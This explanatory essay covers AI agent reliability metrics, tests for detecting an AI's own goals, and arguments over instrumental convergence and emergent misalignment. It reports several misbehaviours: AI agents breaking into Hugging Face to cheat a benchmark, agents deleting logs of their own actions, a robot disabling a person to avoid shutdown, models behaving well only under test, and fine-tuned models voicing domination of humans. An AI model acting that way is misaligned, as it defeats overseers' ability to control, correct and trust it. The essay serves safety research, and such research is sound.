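The test is meant to catch only glaring contradictions, so it can't show that the leading models are fully coherent. It also covers only short questions. Its results don't conflict with the finding on long reasoning, because a model can answer simple questions consistently and still fail differently each time it attempts a long task.

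### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Long jobs are what companies increasingly give to AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, and devised twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** is how far repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
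- **Robustness** is how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, broken tools and changes in the format of data.
- **Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how rarely an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Outcome consistency on one task is (2p − 1)², where p is again the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a model improves from passing a test half the time to passing it 90% of the time, its consistency rises from 0 to 0.64, which suggests growing order, but its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests growing disorder.

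Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether an agent solves a task every time or only sometimes. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each run of every task, it has a 99% chance of solving a given task at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest would get the same benchmark score of 60%.

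Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has general research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the models how confident they were in their work.

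Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual measures moved very differently:

| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | Little improvement |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clear improvement |
| Higher confidence on tasks the agent gets right | Better on airline tasks, no better on GAIA |
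| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement |
| Obeying rules in the airline tasks | Clear improvement |

If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help its owner decide which results to check. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they will fail. They have not become consistently better at recognising which tasks they have failed, and owners need that information to know where to look for mistakes.

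Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, and use different ones from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time, but in a different order. Contrary to what one might expect, most handled broken tools well, while many did worse when a request was reworded.

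A larger study could change some of these findings. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Without those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their accuracy considerably better, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. The researchers also tried only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. GPT-6 Astra and other models released since then may do better.

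Rabanser and colleagues argue that the problem may not disappear as models improve, because success guarantees consistency only when the success rate is at or near 100%, and people keep giving agents harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues' finding on longer tasks also suggests that the problem may persist.

### What a usable threshold would look like

Error incoherence would make a poor danger threshold. A company whose model passes a test in 90% of its runs could lower the model's incoherence score from 0.9 to 0 by making the model fail every time.

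A limit on harmful failures in a particular job would work better. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence from the exact system in use. If the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, it has to test the affected parts again.

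For example, a company that lets an agent pay refunds without human review could define a serious failure as paying the wrong person, skipping the identity check or exceeding a spending limit. It would test the agent on realistic cases, including reworded requests and faulty tools, and let it work alone only if it seriously fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Pan and colleagues would count stopping to ask for help when unsure as a success, so that the test doesn't penalize caution. The company would also need to limit how often the agent may ask, because otherwise an agent that always asked for help and never paid a refund would pass.

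Five runs are far too few for such a test. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent runs with no failures. For one in a million, it would need about three million, and it would have to repeat many of them after each important update. That may be feasible for refunds in a simulator, but not for rare disasters, because nobody can produce enough realistic cases.

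The severity of failures also has to count. To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the rate of violations by their average severity, using 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtract the result from 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with low-severity violations in 4%. They keep safety out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the severity scale stops at 1, so a large mistaken payment gets the same weight as the loss of a hospital's records. The worst kinds of failure therefore need a separate limit.

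Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than a company expects. If each misses a problem 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only once in 10,000 cases. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. In the worst case, the checker misses everything the first agent missed, and the share of problems that both miss stays at 1%.

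A threshold of this kind works best for deciding how much an agent may do unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements as autonomy grows, because an agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of its tasks can still be useful to someone who reviews its work. The test results would be a weak reason to stop developing a model, because they apply to one job under known conditions, and a model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in the tests.

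Reliability scores also don't show what an agent is trying to do. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Suppose two agents each delete a file they should have kept in 1% of their runs. The first deletes files at random, and the second deletes only logs of its own actions. Both could get the same scores for consistency and safety, so someone would have to check which files they deleted to see the difference.

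## How could anyone tell that an AI has goals of its own?

Suppose a company finds that every file an agent wrongly deleted was a log of the agent's own actions. The agent may have been hiding something, or the company may have told it to free up disk space and the logs were the largest files. To settle the matter, someone has to decide what counts as a goal, find a way to detect one, and work out where it came from.

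Some people object that software can't have goals, and that the only goals involved are its user's. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but finds the view less and less useful for AI agents. Levine points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even the person running it asks what it was trying to do.

### Where a goal comes from

An AI system can acquire a goal in at least three ways. A user or developer can assign it, for example by telling an agent to book a flight. The agent can adopt a further goal as a means to the assigned one, as when it searches the user's files for the password to the airline's website. Training can also instil a goal without anyone intending it. If training rewarded bookings with one airline, the agent might keep favouring that airline regardless of what the user wanted.

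The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been a means to another goal. According to *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026), OpenAI's models hacked the company to cheat on a benchmark. Levine notes that hundreds of agents took on the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, gave it to them. Each agent had an assignment of a sort, but no user or developer had asked for the break-in.

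One way to decide which goals are an AI system's own is to give it a different task and see which goals remain. An agent that looked for a password only to book a flight will stop looking when its next task is to translate a letter. If it also prefers one airline, that preference will remain the next time someone asks it to book a flight. Some goals persist because developers trained them in on purpose, such as refusing to help with weapons. Those are assignments from the developer, so by this test only goals that training instilled by accident are fully the system's own.

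The test may not distinguish a goal of the system's own from a means that helps with almost any task, such as getting more computing power, because both would turn up under most assignments. The distinction matters more for the remedy than for the danger. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does much the same harm whatever its reason. But clearer instructions and limits on permitted methods might prevent a harmful means, while a goal left over from training will probably take more training to remove.

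### Goals as a way of predicting

The best-known account of what it is to have a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The first is to work from the physics of what it is made of. The second is to work from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

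Dennett argued that if we can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires, then it really does have them. This standard might seem to include even a lectern. In his example, supposing that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett answered that this supposition adds nothing, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win is more useful, because it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

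Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a probability. They compared two sets of hypotheses about a system. In one set it is a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules, and in the other it is an agent that pursues some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. If both start out equally likely, then

P(agent) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

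The test used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent hypotheses as under the device ones. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, its path was much more likely under the device hypotheses. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would have been even less likely to get there.

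Whether something is judged to be an agent can depend on the observer's assumptions. In one case, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned back to fetch the green one. For the same movements, the agent description came out far more probable if the hypotheses allowed an agent to change its mind, but the device description came out more probable if they didn't. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and expect it to vary with what the observer already knows.

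*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Applying this definition requires an experiment rather than observation alone. Suppose somebody swaps the contents of two rooms and lets the system find out. A system that had been going left to get something in the left-hand room will start going right, while one that merely had a habit of turning left will carry on as before.

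### A choice between two doors

The probability that a system is an agent doesn't show how strongly it pursues any particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures that strength by how much better than chance a tester who assumes the system has that goal can predict its behaviour.

Suppose there are two doors with a reward behind one of them, and the system can see which. The tester predicts its choices with a model of a reward-seeker that may make mistakes:

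predicted probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected reward)

If β is 0, the model predicts random choices. The larger β is, the more reliably the imaginary reward-seeker picks the better door. The tester chooses the β that fits the system's behaviour best and then calculates

goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)

where n is the number of options. The last term is what a tester would score by guessing. If the system takes the door with the reward 90% of the time, the best-fitting model also gives that door a probability of 90%, so the score is

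0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368

| How often the system takes the door with the reward | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.368 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

The top score is ln 2, which means that each time the system takes the right door, it doubles the odds that it is seeking the reward rather than choosing at random. After ten right choices in a row, the evidence favours reward-seeking by 1,024 to 1. For a system that is right 90% of the time, ten choices typically give odds of about 40 to 1.

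The bottom row of the table is correct, because a system that never takes the door with the reward must be avoiding it, which is as goal-directed as always taking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The sign is essential for safety, because without it a system that always avoids a harmful outcome would get the same score as one that always brings it about.

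No single cut-off would work for all tasks either. With four doors instead of two, perfect reward-seeking scores ln 4, or 1.386, and a long series of decisions can score far higher. A limit of 1 would never stop a system that faces only one choice between two doors.

MacDermott and colleagues also have a version of the test for when the tester doesn't know which goal to look for. A computer searches a set of candidate goals and reports the highest score. The researchers tried it in a small grid world with a cliff, on systems built to reach a target area as well as possible. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because more routes would have succeeded anyway. The unknown-goal score stayed high. The systems always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted their behaviour better than the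 goal the researchers had set.

The score also depends on which outcomes the tester includes. If they include the system's own actions, any system that always responds in the same way gets a perfect score, because it appears to want to do exactly what it does. This is the same problem as with the lectern, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the tester leaves out the outcome the system is actually pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

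In the example of the deleted logs, if each mistaken deletion is a choice between a log and some other file, an agent that always deletes the log scores 0.693 per deletion, and one that deletes at random scores 0. But the tester will see this difference only if they thought to count deleted logs as an outcome.

Testers also can't tell from a high score whether a system pursues a goal for its own sake or as a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Testers therefore don't have to wait a week for evidence, but a system whose only goal concerns next week could also score high for tomorrow.

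### How hard a model tries

The two-door measure treats every wrong choice alike, whether the system didn't care about the reward or couldn't work out where it was. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

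Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm if it used its abilities fully, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. The score measures how fully a model uses the ability it has, so a clumsy model can score 1 and a highly capable one can score close to 0.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%, so it had to take several to get a good estimate. There were four tasks:

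- building the tallest tower from two blocks after measuring them
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- dividing them and then building the towers, despite random disturbances and distracting text
- doing all of this with blocks of unknown height

The researchers tested each model's capabilities by giving it the steps of a task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and recording its errors. They then used those errors to simulate 10,000 times how well the model would do on the whole task if it tried its best. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

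Most of the models did less than they were capable of. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and may have done so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers from instructions but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so it scored lower than its skill would suggest.

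The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure picks up a lasting trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

These models are old now, and the tests covered only block-stacking. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The method also depends on models trying their best on the separate steps. A model that held back on those steps would look less able than it is, so its score on the whole task would be too high.

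A low score is hard to interpret as evidence of unassigned goals. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A hidden aim that conflicted with the task could also lower the score, and so could carelessness. A model with a hidden aim could still score high if nothing in the task conflicted with that aim. Everitt and colleagues state that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

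They also give a reason not to want the highest possible score. A model that used every ability it had to pursue its assigned goal might be more likely to adopt harmful methods. Many moral rules limit how far people may go in pursuing a goal. For example, someone may try to make money, but not by fraud.

### Looking inside the model

A deeper weakness of behavioural tests is that a model with a bad goal may behave well for as long as that suits the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines such tests with an examination of the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to move square by square across a map to a goal.

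The model made the correct move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model probably wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could use a means to an assigned end. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another test, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, while a model with no preference for the key would be expected to collect it in about half.

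Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, this is a small example of a tendency towards something that nobody asked for. The tendency was weak, though. With the door gone, the model still reached its destination in 99% of runs, and in the two-route test it succeeded only slightly less often with the key (71%) than without it (76%). The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, so some of the detours may have been sensible caution.

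 The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, so some of the detours may have been sensible caution.

The researchers trained probes, small programs that predict particular facts from the model's activations. The best probe identified what was on a given square about 70% of the time, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For the next five moves, the best result was 7%, against 0.1% for guessing, so the activations contained at least traces of a plan.

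The researchers also used the recovered maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the recovered map had been accurate, and they conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit a faulty map by chance. The moves as a whole also fitted the real grid better (87%) than the recovered map (83%).

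It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. The researchers couldn't change the model's choices by altering activations in a single layer; they had to alter every layer at once. More importantly, the probes showed where the model represented the goal square, but not that it was trying to reach it. A system trying to avoid the square would also need to represent its position.

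### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or its internals, partly because any behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from another mouse. Testers could rule out some of these goals by changing the food or the timing, but each test would leave finer distinctions unresolved.

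Goals are also harder to infer when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable, so the usual shortcut is to treat each agent as if the others didn't influence it. That would be a bad assumption in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where one AI agent gave hundreds of others their goal.

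They don't think examining a system's internals solves the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may be looking only for something yellow, and cheese is its goal because the yellow things around it are cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which looks for signs of goal-directedness in a network's internals. To show why they expect this approach to fail, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a fairly weak test because it used raw weights, while probes of language models usually use activations.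 Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the problem may be the classifier.

Dennett had already answered much of this. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he treated having beliefs and desires as relative to someone trying to predict the system. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he discouraged the reading that goals exist only in the observer's mind. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

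The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they didn't also see that the broker was ordering 500 shares, they would miss something real, because he could have placed the same order with different movements and the market would have reacted the same way. Similarly, an engineer who could calculate every number in an AI system might still fail to notice that it deletes its logs by whatever method is available.

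Dennett accepted that two accounts of what somebody wants may predict their behavior equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. He thought this hardly mattered for people, because their lives are so complicated that few accounts fit them. A thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so it is hard to say that it wants a warm room. If engineers gave it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer accounts of what it wants would fit.

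This may not carry over to language models, which are complicated but behave very differently from one prompt to the next. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical than Dennett. It holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from other systems even in principle.

For a danger threshold, the ambiguity matters only where the rival accounts predict different behavior. An agent that deletes its logs may want the logs gone, or it may want to avoid criticism. Either way, the company has a reason to back up the logs. But an agent that wants to avoid criticism may also lie to an auditor, and the company would have to test that separately. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a tester can't measure a system's goal directly, as one can measure its temperature. Two teams could still agree on candidate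 goals and tests, and then get the same answer about which goal best predicts the system's behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

They propose putting many agents into a realistic simulation and watching what the agents do, such as whether they persist or respect norms, without first deciding what the agents want. They admit that the simulation may not stay realistic for long, because people's uses of AI keep changing.

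### Searching for a goal nobody has named

Most of these measures test how well a system pursues a goal that the tester already has in mind. Everitt and colleagues wrote the goal into the prompt. Arghal and colleagues had put a key on the map, which is how they noticed that it attracted the system. A threshold based on unassigned goals requires a way to find goals that no one has specified, and a wider search has its own problems.

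If testers try enough candidate goals, one of them will fit a system's choices by luck. Suppose a system chooses at random between two options ten times, and the testers compare its choices with 1,000 unrelated candidate goals. Each goal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting all ten choices, so there is a 62% chance that at least one does. The testers would then seem to have found a goal in a system that has none. Testers can guard against this by writing down the suspected goal and then testing it on new choices. A goal that had fitted by luck would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting the next ten as well.

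The new tests also have to separate the suspected goal from the assigned one. Suppose the room with the reward always has an internet connection. A system that always chooses that room scores 0.693 both for wanting the reward and for wanting the connection. If the testers place the connection behind either door at random, a system that only wants the reward will still score 0.693 for the reward, but its score for the connection will fall to 0. A system that gives up the reward to get online will show the opposite pattern. To find out whether the system wants the connection only as a means to its assigned goal, the testers can change the assignment to one where the connection is of no use.

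Even a goal that passes all these tests may be harmless, such as collecting keys. Someone still has to judge what the system would do to reach the goal and how much damage it could cause, so its capabilities and affordances still matter. The tests also cover only the situations that testers create. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal which predicts behaviour well in one setting may fail to do so in another, so a system that sought only rewards in the laboratory might seek something else outside it.

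No list of candidates will be complete, but testers can reasonably start with mistakes that keep going in the same direction. The company with the deleted logs could give the agent plenty of disk space, make the logs smaller than the other files, and see which files it deletes next.

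## Must an AI be hostile to humans to be dangerous?

Hostility in the strict sense means seeking to harm humans as such. An agent can delete its own logs without wishing anyone harm. In films, dangerous machines tend to turn on people openly. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, cites two famous examples. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, attacks its crew, and Skynet in *The Terminator* becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. HAL arguably isn't hostile in the strict sense, because it attacks the crew to save itself.

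Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI don't expect hatred to cause it. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Stephen Hawking wrote in answers that Tegmark (2015) published in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking's example was someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without having anything against ants. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* also uses the anthill, and calls the fear of machines turning evil a red herring. (These are not independent opinions, since Hawking was on the institute's advisory board.)

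The anthill analogy shows how a powerful system could do harm without malice. But it depends on the system having a project that people are in the way of, and critics dispute that this is likely.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our often violent primate ancestors, clever individuals gained status and had more offspring. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so they don't need a survival instinct. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with an urge to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

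The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear of an AI takeover to worrying that jets, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

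This is a convincing argument against the hostile AI of films, but most of the people it targets already agree with it. Hawking also thought that a designed AI could in principle have any goal, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied to Pinker that no serious AI expert worries about an "evil" superintelligence. The argument that intelligence doesn't make a system want power also implies that intelligence doesn't make it care about people.

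### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that a system could become dangerous while pursuing almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system will probably do better if it keeps running and has more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a short version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

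In a 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell argued that a robot could have reason to disable a person without feeling hatred or having a built-in survival instinct. In his example, with numbers invented here for illustration, a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, but it has a button that disables that person first. Its expected score is 0.95 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it, so pressing is the better plan.

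LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 points for pressing the button would be enough, since pressing would then be worth only 0.9. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 50%, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.5, and the robot will press it despite the penalty. A penalty of 10 points would prevent this, but the robot might still lock the door to keep people away from its off switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into the objective.

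LeCun also expected people to correct bad objectives quickly, and said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers try to correct AI by punishing the power-seeking they notice, they may reward systems that seek power discreetly.

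Zador objected instead that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because they fight back. He added that a robot too powerful for people to threaten could protect its off switch harmlessly, for instance with a force field. This did not reassure Russell, who wants to avoid robots that nobody can switch off. Zador's first point is a good one for weak systems, but it depends on people being able to win the fight, so it makes capability more important, as Hawking would have expected.

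The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought much of the disagreement was about how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could give machines suitable goals, while Russell didn't want to take even the remaining risk with human survival at stake.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell's robot is a single example, and he chose its rules. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best plan looks like across a great many goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well a system could do from a given position, averaged over those goals.

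In the simplest case, each possible outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. A system with only one available outcome gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose the better of two, it averages 2/3, and if it can choose the best of n, it averages n/(n + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten outcomes. The system has more power where it has more options, whatever its goals are.

Suppose a system can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each possible ranking of the four outcomes from best to worst represents a different goal. Being off comes first for a quarter of these goals, so staying on is the best choice for the other three-quarters.

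Turner and colleagues prove that if the options on one branch include a copy of those on another, plus some extra, the best plan for most goals is to take the branch with more options. "Most" means at least half of the shuffled versions of any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three-quarters for one of their examples. It adds that the true share can be far higher, and that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

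The proof assumes that the system always finds the best possible plan, which no trained model does. It also assumes that the system takes future outcomes into account. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a system that considers only its next step has no preference for the branch with more options.

The theorem also counts goals without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose them. Even if only one goal in a million makes Pac-Man die at once, a programmer can still pick that goal. Seeking power, in the theorem's sense, includes very mild behaviour, such as a person saving money instead of spending it or a program continuing to run. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and they left extending the theory to trained systems for later work.

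The theorem is an answer to the objection that people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine them as human, but it doesn't show that any real system will try to take power from people.

### From useful to likely

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for an existential threat from AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the power-seeking theorems establish. More money would help most people with their plans, but few rob banks or spend their lives getting rich. Acquiring power takes effort, and people care about other things. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to threaten humanity, and that neither their other goals nor people would stop them.

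*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited claim, and also points to the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin as a sceptic. It finds that power is a convergent goal under several formal definitions, but that this is more likely to predict what systems do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems plausible. A delivery robot gains little from a second van, and may get into trouble for taking one. But if a system could control every van, road and warehouse, that control would help it with almost any delivery. On this view, the danger from an ordinary goal depends on what the system can do and what its surroundings let it do.

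Pinker also objects to the usual stories about misunderstood instructions, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole world into them. He considers these stories self-refuting, because understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, and a system brilliant enough to do this would understand that nobody wanted it.

He is right about understanding, and today's language models rarely take a request absurdly literally. But if, as he argued earlier, being smart is different from wanting something, then a system can know exactly what people want and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark probably didn't think its designers had intended this.

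Malice can also come from a user, and then the model's own attitude to humans hardly matters as long as it obeys.

### Training that made models hostile

Language models do sometimes produce hostile statements, and researchers have caused this by accident. Betley and colleagues gave the finished model GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the task concerned people or politics. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. One answer included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

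*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

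Wang and colleagues counted any malicious, illegal or unethical answer, so these rates don't measure how often a model expresses hatred of humans. Only three of their 44 test questions asked for opinions about humans, and five concerned power. The insecure-code models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while the models trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user with bad advice.

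The rate of misaligned answers also varies widely between studies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found 17% to 35% in four models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.3 70B gave 6% misaligned answers in Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), but 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), after training on risky financial advice. Misalignment also varies by question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), so a rule that set a maximum share of hostile answers would also have to specify the questions.

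The leading explanation is that the model takes on the role of a bad character. Wang and colleagues used a program that breaks a model's activations into about two million simpler features. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. A model probably learns many such characters from the text it reads in pretraining. Training on bad advice then favours the characters who would give it, and the model picks up their other habits as well.

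Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening just one of these features in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any fine-tuning had produced. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model first turned the same material into questions and answers.

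Natural selection shaped the people who wrote a language model's training text, though not the model itself. A model can therefore pick up a villain's talk of domination from that text without having a survival instinct of its own, which weakens the argument from evolution.

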